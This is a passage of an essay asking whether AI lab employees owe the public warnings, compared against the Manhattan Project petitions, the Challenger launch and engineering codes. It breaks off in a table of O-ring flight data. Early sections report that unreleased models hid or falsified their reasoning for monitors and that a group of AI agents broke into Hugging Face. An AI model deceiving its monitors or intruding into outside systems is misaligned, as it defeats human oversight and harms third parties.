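# The Manhattan Project, Challenger and engineering codes as guides to what AI lab employees owe the public

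## How a historical comparison is supposed to show what an AI insider owes

An AI insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a frontier lab who knows things about its AI systems that the public does not. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether AI insiders must warn the public of dangers they see at work, and how much they must risk to do it. The job is new and has no settled tradition, so people who argue about it often turn to older cases. In 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, protested against the plans for using it on Japan. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.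 People also cite engineering codes of ethics, whose paramountcy clause requires engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount.

### What insiders know

Much of an insider's knowledge concerns models that no outsider has used. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing over whether to release such models at all, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold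 back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Readers cannot check either account because the sources are anonymous and the models are not public.

Outsiders also tend to hear about accidents late. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. By their account, the company kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. All three advocate for AI whistleblowers and were arguing a case, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the delay: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

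Insiders differ in what they know. A researcher who runs containment tests may know of a specific failure, while a contractor who labels training data may know little more than a careful newspaper reader.

### Employer, law and public

An AI insider's obligations to the employer are the easiest to state because they are in the contract. Staff promise to keep what they learn confidential, since a leak can give trade secrets to a competitor. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* is sympathetic to whistleblowers but grants that executives have reason to fear staff who release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

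An employer may treat a conversation as a breach of confidentiality when the employee considers it safety work. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no more specific reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for a breach of trust or to punish them for speaking out.

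Courts can enforce a confidentiality agreement, and whistleblower statutes can protect a person who breaks one. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law. A danger can be grave without being illegal, so an insider who fears that a future model will escape control may have no violation to report.

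The public signed no contract and bears much of the risk. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) based *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on this imbalance. They argued that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society, so current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. California has since required some transparency by law, which weakens the premise a little. Even if the premise holds, it shows that insiders are well placed to warn the public. Showing that they must do so takes a further argument, which people try to supply with a precedent.

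### From objecting in a meeting to going outside

An insider who decides to act has several options, roughly from mild to strong. Internal dissent means objecting to a decision through channels inside the organisation. It breaks no confidence, and the public usually doesn't hear of it. It can still have effects. Researchers and other employees told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

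A joint public letter takes the disagreement beyond the lab, but people can sign it without revealing anything confidential, and signing as a group gives each of them some protection. More than 1,000 people signed one such petition in 2026.

An employee who resigns without a statement withdraws their labour but tells outsiders almost nothing, while one who makes a statement uses the departure to get a hearing. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed openly endorsed his concerns.

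Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, without the organisation's approval, to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, legislator or journalist. It is rarely the first step. A reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and go to the press only when that fails.

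The ordering is rough, since someone who resigns quietly may give up far more money than someone who signs a letter, and do less to inform anyone. The ordering matters because a precedent for one act is not automatically a precedent for another. Even if history shows that an engineer ought to object when managers overlook a hazard, it does not follow that she ought to contact a newspaper once they have overruled her.

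### The "Right to Warn" letter

Before the disputes of 2026, the best-known attempt by AI insiders to change the terms on which they could speak grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI. He had spent two years on its governance and safety teams, mainly doing forecasting. He announced in April 2024 that he had left. In May he added that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 to $2 million.

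On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and never to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. The secrecy clause helps to explain why so few outsiders had heard of the arrangement. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

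Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that suggested otherwise, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers and released most former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

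The letter followed on 4 June. It had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six did not. All four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous; the only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Three senior AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

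1. to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to retaliate by withholding vested benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take concerns to those bodies or to the public so long as they protect trade secrets;
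4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their last request, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

The letter gave few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's accompanying interview with *The New York Times*, about Microsoft's testing of a chatbot, which Microsoft denied. It also noted that confidentiality agreements may have kept the signatories from saying more. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns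 that October.

The right-to-warn letter later became a well-known precedent itself, but it contains no historical comparison. It doesn't mention the Manhattan Project, Challenger or any engineering code. The signatories wrote that they were not the first to speak about these issues, and gave "the history of such cases across the industry" as a reason to fear retaliation, but they named no case. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, elsewhere likened protection for such warnings to fire alarms in schools, which is an illustration rather than a precedent. The signatories had little need for a precedent because they were asking for a right to warn, which leaves an insider free to keep quiet. People who cite the Manhattan Project or Challenger usually want the stronger conclusion that keeping quiet would be wrong.

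### The form of the argument

To get from an old case to that conclusion takes an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard form, which starts from a familiar "source" and reasons to a disputed "target". Applied to duties, it runs like this:

1. The source case and the target case share certain known features. (In both, say, a technical employee knows of a serious danger that the public cannot see.)
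2. In the source case, the employee had a certain duty.
3. The two cases also differ in certain known ways.
4. So it is plausible, despite the differences, that the employee in the target case has the same duty or a similar one.

An argument from analogy can show at most that its conclusion is plausible, because the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. Nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities does not work, because many of them are irrelevant and a single relevant difference can be enough to defeat the argument.

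In 1932, for example, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed reasonable care to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle. She had had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. The crane resembled the lift in most respects, but the workman's opportunity to inspect it decided the case. If the opportunity to inspect also matters for warnings, an insider owes more candour about an unreleased model, which the public cannot test, than about a released one.

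Arguments about duty start from a claim that is often easier to dispute than the starting point of a scientific analogy. When astronomers reasoned from Earth to life on Mars, nobody doubted that Earth had life. Whether a scientist in 1945 had a duty to protest is a moral judgement, so a critic can accept every likeness to AI and still reject step 2. Those who accept step 2 still have to say where the duty came from. A duty that came from a professional licence does not carry over to a machine-learning researcher who holds none, but one that came from knowing about a danger that others could not see may carry over.

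Two of the encyclopedia's rules of thumb are especially relevant to AI insiders. The first is that a modest conclusion is easier to support than an ambitious one, so a comparison may justify speaking up to a manager but fall well short of justifying a leak of test results. The second is that several analogies strengthen a case when they support the same conclusion, so the Manhattan Project, Challenger and the engineering codes don't strengthen one another if they support different acts.

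### Four questions for each precedent

To judge which similarities between cases are relevant, it helps to ask what the person knew, what their role was, what they could have done, and what that could have changed.

Knowledge differs in kind as well as in amount. An engineer may have measurements of a failing part, or only a forecast of what a technology will do once it exists. AI insiders have both kinds of knowledge. The Hugging Face break-in was a real event that investigators could reconstruct. The fear that much smarter models will deceive their testers is partly a prediction, even if current models already show signs of deception. A precedent based on measurements gives less support to a warning based on a forecast than to one based on measurements.

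An employee's responsibility depends on their role. Someone whose job is to judge whether a system is safe is responsible for giving that judgment, even though managers may not want to hear it. A colleague who builds the system is responsible for having helped create the danger. Former employees like Kokotajlo can no longer object in internal meetings, and they may still be under a confidentiality agreement.

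It is hard to blame people for not using a channel that did not exist, or for choosing a milder act when a stronger one would have ruined them. Before May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to risk their vested equity to stay free to criticise the company. Formal channels have improved since, but Transformer noted in late 2025 that OpenAI's ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

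AI researchers may be better placed than most employees to make a difference by acting. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from early 2025, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and argues that losing staff could be fatal to a lab. Curi reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, which suggests but does not prove that the criticism was the cause. The Brookings commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. That is discouraging for anyone who thinks the duty to warn rests on its results, but those who think the public is owed the truth regardless can still treat a warning that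 failed in 1945 or 1986 as a precedent.

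## The Manhattan Project scientists: protesting, staying and leaving

Leo Szilard, the best-known protester of 1945, had also helped to start the project. He was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, and he feared that Germany, where scientists had discovered nuclear fission, would build a bomb first. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt urging work on atomic power and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. His reasoning is now called the race argument, which holds that one must build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise build it first. The Chicago scientists who later protested had accepted this argument, and they spoke up once Germany was out of the war.

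### A demonstration on a barren island

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the first bombs were almost ready. At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, seven scientists chaired by the physicist James Franck wrote a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), for the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. They claimed no authority on national policy, but gave a reason for writing that an AI insider could also give: they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and they felt it their duty to make the government study it.

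The Franck Report argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mostly on strategic grounds. Physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, so the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. If it dropped one on Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it later proposed to ban such weapons, and an arms race would follow. Franck and his colleagues wanted to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If international control looked hopeless, they thought it might be better to delay even the demonstration to protect the American lead.

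Some of these forecasts were good. The scientists guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. But the case shows insiders reasoning well about a technology's consequences before there was anything to measure. Many people who worry about future AI are in the same position.

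Franck took the report to Washington himself. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save.

Compton also sat on the government's four-man scientific panel, with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 June, the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon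 beforehand. On 21 June, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on military use and favoured using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant with other buildings around it (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

The panel members ended by saying they had no special competence in political, social and military problems, which is odd given the advice they had just offered. They knew at least as much about the bomb as Franck did, yet they concluded that technical knowledge gave them no special say over its use. An AI researcher who thinks that release decisions belong to somebody else can cite them as a precedent. But the panel was deferring to a president and his officials, whereas an AI researcher who defers to management is deferring to a company with a product to sell.

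### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted to put the moral objection to President Truman. On 4 July he sent a draft petition to colleagues at other sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) granted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted the scientists on record anyway. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and the scientists would risk only their superiors' displeasure. He also argued that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because nobody else could form an opinion.

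The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard and 69 co-signers conceded that atomic attacks might well be effective. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Like Franck's committee, they objected to a particular use of the bomb and did not ask for work on it to stop.

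Howard Gest signed a related petition at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. In his later account, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reports that colleagues pressed a reluctant Szilard to use official channels. Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference and never saw it.

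A War Department captain recorded the reasoning in a memorandum the following May. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to give their views through the scientific panel. Officials thus used the panel as a reason to ignore views that scientists sent by other routes.

It is hard to say how many scientists agreed with Szilard. Gest counted about 150 signatures across the versions of his petition. In a poll at Chicago, 15% of the scientists who took part chose whatever military use would be most effective, and 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols added the two figures together and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb. A magazine later added the 46% to those who wanted a demonstration in America, and got 72% for a demonstration.

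The petition might not have changed anything even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to give Japan no warning. He met Truman and argued that an invasion would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had thought carefully about it.

Szilard had been too confident about the risks. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* records that Groves was looking for evidence against him on the day Szilard wrote his covering letter. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", probably to retaliate. After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to make the petition public, but Groves had it classified again, and it stayed secret until 1958. Szilard later wrote a story in which a Russian court tries him as a war criminal. In the story, he offers the petition in his defence, and the prosecutor objects that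 he should have known better than to send it through Groves.

The events of 1945 offer little more than that joke to justify a leak. The scientists protested internally and mostly kept to wartime secrecy. Someone looking for a precedent for going to a newspaper can argue that the failure of these internal channels shows why it may be necessary, but the scientists did not do it themselves.

### Rotblat's quiet departure

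Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had left by then. He had joined the work because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The remark shocked him, but he stayed another nine months. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he had seen on arrival that the job was too big for Germany to finish in time, but he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

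Rotblat was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The security service had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The service's chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted on silence, and they agreed Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. After the war he campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared a Nobel Peace Prize. His reasons for leaving became public only in 1985, according to the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*.

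Wellerstein also reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the authorities partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves distrusted foreign scientists who might carry secrets back to Europe, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. For some years after he left, Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

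His explanation of why others stayed may be the most useful part of his account for people at AI labs. Some wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and put off the debate until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat's departure had no effect as a warning at the time, because nobody at Los Alamos knew it was one. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and made his criticism public, so colleagues could take a position on it, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, wrote a reply. Rotblat is a good precedent for leaving when one's reason for joining has gone, but a poor one for leaving to warn people, as Coxon did.

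### The employee letters of 2026

The two large employee letters of 2026 resemble the petitions of 1945 in different ways. "We Will Not Be Divided", published in February, concerned military use of AI. It is the closer match in subject, because the people who made a technology objected to what others might do with it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) had 1,171 signatories in an early version and later more than 1,300. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, and did not ask for a halt or an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

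Both letters were public, unlike the 1945 petitions, which had to go up a chain of command. More surprisingly, the second was signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It is as if Groves had signed Szilard's petition. These signatures give the request more weight in Washington, but they make the letter a weak example of dissent. An employee who signs alongside the chief executive has not told the company anything unwelcome, and may still have an objection to raise about what their own lab is doing.

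### Which duty people take from 1945

Writers who agree that the Manhattan Project holds lessons for AI staff disagree about what those lessons are. The physicist Michael Nielsen drew the mildest one in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk he gave to AI workers before a screening of the film. He described a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, this person mentioned having a nice house and car in the meantime. Nielsen thought that people who fear AI and build it anyway are in a position similar to that of the Manhattan Project's participants. But he was not yet confident about which choice to recommend, and asked his listeners to study the different choices the scientists made.

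In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen argues that people who create a revolutionary technology have a responsibility to help society deal with its dangers. They should inform political leaders, help design regulation, and leave the major decisions to an open democratic process. His best evidence comes from after the war, when the Chicago scientists had far more success campaigning in public than they'd had petitioning in secret. They lectured, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and helped pass the law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

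In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper treats people who refused to join the project or left it as models. Cooper pairs Rotblat with Lise Meitner, a physicist who turned down an invitation to join, and likens recent resignations over the use of copyrighted training data to Rotblat's. Cooper also recalls the Google employees who in 2018 pressed the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract. They succeeded, unlike the scientists who protested in the summer of 1945.

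Writers disagree about how much power the scientists had. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, written for Forbes in August 2026, stresses that they saw the risks but "felt impotent", and finds AI engineers raising similar alarms. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an essay published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. Both descriptions were accurate at different times. In 1939 a letter from two physicists helped to start a weapons programme. By July 1945 the Army had its bombs, and a petition with 70 signatures did not get past a general's office. If that pattern holds for AI, staff should object while the lab still needs them to finish the work, since they may have little influence once a system exists.

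### What the race argument could justify

Hansen considers the Einstein–Szilard letter the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility. Einstein later regretted his part, and said he would not have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Which view is right depends on what the scientists could have known, and when.

In 1939 the scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. But by the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, German officials had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The British were convinced of this by the summer of 1943, months after Los Alamos opened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) reports that a British intelligence adviser told Groves so that year, and Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe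 you." In November 1944, eight months before the first test, an American mission found documents in Strasbourg that confirmed it. Groves tried to limit how far the news spread.

The race argument was reasonable at the start and false within about three years, but people were still using it two years after that. Groves held that he had to assume Germany was making a full effort until he had positive proof that it wasn't. Rotblat's worry about a shortcut was a milder form of the same reasoning. By that standard, almost any race can go on indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a secret rival is idle. When proof about Germany did arrive, most scientists stayed, many of them now persuaded that the bomb would end the war with Japan.

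American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones. People also underestimate their rivals. After Hiroshima, Groves expected the Soviets to need at least ten years to build a bomb.

AI staff can know more about their competitors than Szilard knew about Germany. They can use a rival's released models and read its papers, and some have worked there. They can't see its unreleased models or tell whether a foreign government is planning a crash programme. The companies, at least, really are racing each other. In *Pacing the Frontier*, people from several of them said they were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Scientists in 1939 could not have asked Hitler's physicists to sign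 a joint letter, but employees of rival AI companies could sign one together. Where each side is racing mainly because the others are, showing that they would all accept a slower pace removes part of the reason to hurry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing.

The argument has a further gap when people apply it to AI. An American bomb could deter a German one, so being first, or at least not last, offered some protection. If the danger is that the builders lose control of their own system, being first protects nobody. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* rejects the race on similar grounds. Someone who fears a rival's deliberate misuse of AI more than an accident can still make the case for racing, but they need evidence about the rival. At a minimum, a person who joined a lab because of the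 race ought to keep checking whether it is real and ask what they would do if it weren't, as Rotblat did, though slowly.

### Objections to the comparison

The computer scientist Theodore Kim and the physicist Shelly Lesher think the comparison flatters AI. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, they argue that duty and patriotism drove the nuclear scientists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, while greed drives AI. Rotblat remembered curiosity and career worries among the scientists, which suggests that their motives in 1945 were more mixed. Even if Kim and Lesher are right, they have only ruled out one excuse for building AI. People who create a danger for money still have a duty to warn the public, and owe it at least as much candour as those who did so to defeat Hitler. Kim and Lesher liken the ethics researchers whom Google dismissed after they tried to publish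 a warning about large language models to Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more damaging point in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, which is that the bomb was a clear target from the moment physicists split the atom, while nobody knows quite what AI development is heading towards. Szilard could name the act he opposed and the condition that would make it acceptable, but an AI insider who fears some future model often can't, and a vague warning is easy to ignore. Franck's report shows that a forecast can still be worth delivering. Lambert also complains that AI safety lacks specific measures of what would count as alarming, and wants labs to publish theirs. His criticism suggests that a good warning would include such measures, which insiders are well placed to supply.

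In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Joseph Martin and Marta Halina point out that the bomb programme gathered the leading experts under one military authority, with one well-defined problem and a terrifying enemy, while AI development is spread across competing businesses. In 1945 one president could have granted Szilard's whole request, but a researcher who persuades one AI company to stop has not stopped the others. This is a reason to prefer joint letters and appeals to government over a lone resignation. Martin and Halina do accept one discouraging similarity, which is that the specialists who create a technology often have little say in how others use it.

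In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) discusses how nuclear comparisons affect government policy. She notes that a 2024 report to Congress recommended a programme on the Manhattan model to acquire advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She identifies three neglected parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. That framing has little bearing on what an employee owes, because a critic of it can reject a state crash programme and still think that Szilard was right to protest.

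Her point about command does apply to individual employees. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who can release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Congress and the public at least know that the president has this power and can argue about limiting it. When an executive decides whether to release a model that outsiders have never tested, the employees who have tested it may be the only people who can object in time.

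## The Challenger engineers: warning inside and being overruled

Unlike Franck and Szilard, the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could point to damaged parts from earlier flights as evidence. They worked for Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's two booster rockets. Some had been pressing their managers about the problem for months before they lost the argument in a single evening.

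### A seal that stiffened in the cold

Thiokol built each booster in stacked segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap that the rings had to fill. Tests suggested that the second ring could back up the first for about 170 milliseconds, but probably not for much longer. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly, so on a cold day the first ring might seal too late for the second to help. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

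Gas first got past an inner ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After the coldest launch, in January 1985, Boisjoly found coal-black grease between the rings. On 31 July he wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, and copied Allan McDonald, a manager on the booster programme, according to the Online Ethics Center. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) quotes his warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" if the company did not fix the joint.

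Thiokol had a task force working on the problem, but the shuttle kept flying. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

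### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall as low as 18°F. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and presented their concerns to NASA by telephone that evening. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The engineers were saying that nobody knew how much colder it could safely get, not that the seals would fail at 52°F.

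George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

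Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the argument again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. He later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. The company also faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal.

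At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger lifted off the next morning in 36°F air and broke apart 73 seconds later, after the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster failed.

The silence on the telephone line mattered because the NASA officials had not heard the argument in Utah. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who had opposed the launch, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying that there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly did not share that regret, because he thought "we were talking to the right people". The evidence better supports Russell. Four top launch officials testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he would have objected had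 he known how many engineers were opposed. Lucas's claim was easy to make after the accident, but Hardy had said during the call that he would not overrule the contractor.

The engineers had an option between accepting defeat and calling a newspaper. They could make sure that the people approving the launch knew they still objected. McDonald, who was in Florida, came closest to doing this. He kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, but they didn't pass his concerns on to the officials above them. An AI insider who loses an argument with a manager can likewise ask the manager to pass the objection on to whoever approves the release, and can check that this happened.

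### Speaking outside afterwards

No Thiokol engineer went to the press or to Congress before the launch. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's input and then decide. His dissent before the accident was all internal, though people often call him a whistleblower.

The outside disclosures began two weeks after the deaths. At a closed hearing on 10 February, Mulloy testified that everyone had concluded the temperature was no problem. McDonald stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. He and Boisjoly testified formally four days later. On 19 February Boisjoly and another engineer, Bob Ebeling, described the conference call to NPR reporters, although Thiokol had ordered them not to talk. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs. The engineers'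 disclosures corrected a misleading official account, and NASA later changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team.

After Thiokol demoted McDonald, members of Congress vowed that the company would never get another NASA contract if it punished the engineers. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, the company kept him away from the redesign, and he went on sick leave within months. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

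### What the flight data showed

The argument on the telephone turned largely on two flights, the one at 53°F with the worst soot and the one at 75°F. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of all 23 earlier flights with usable data. Their introduction, which Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints for statistics students, identifies a basic mistake. People had looked only at the seven flights with O-ring damage, which were spread across warm and cold days. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these had nothing to add. With all the flights included, the pattern is hard to miss:

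| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 65°F or below | 4 | 4 |
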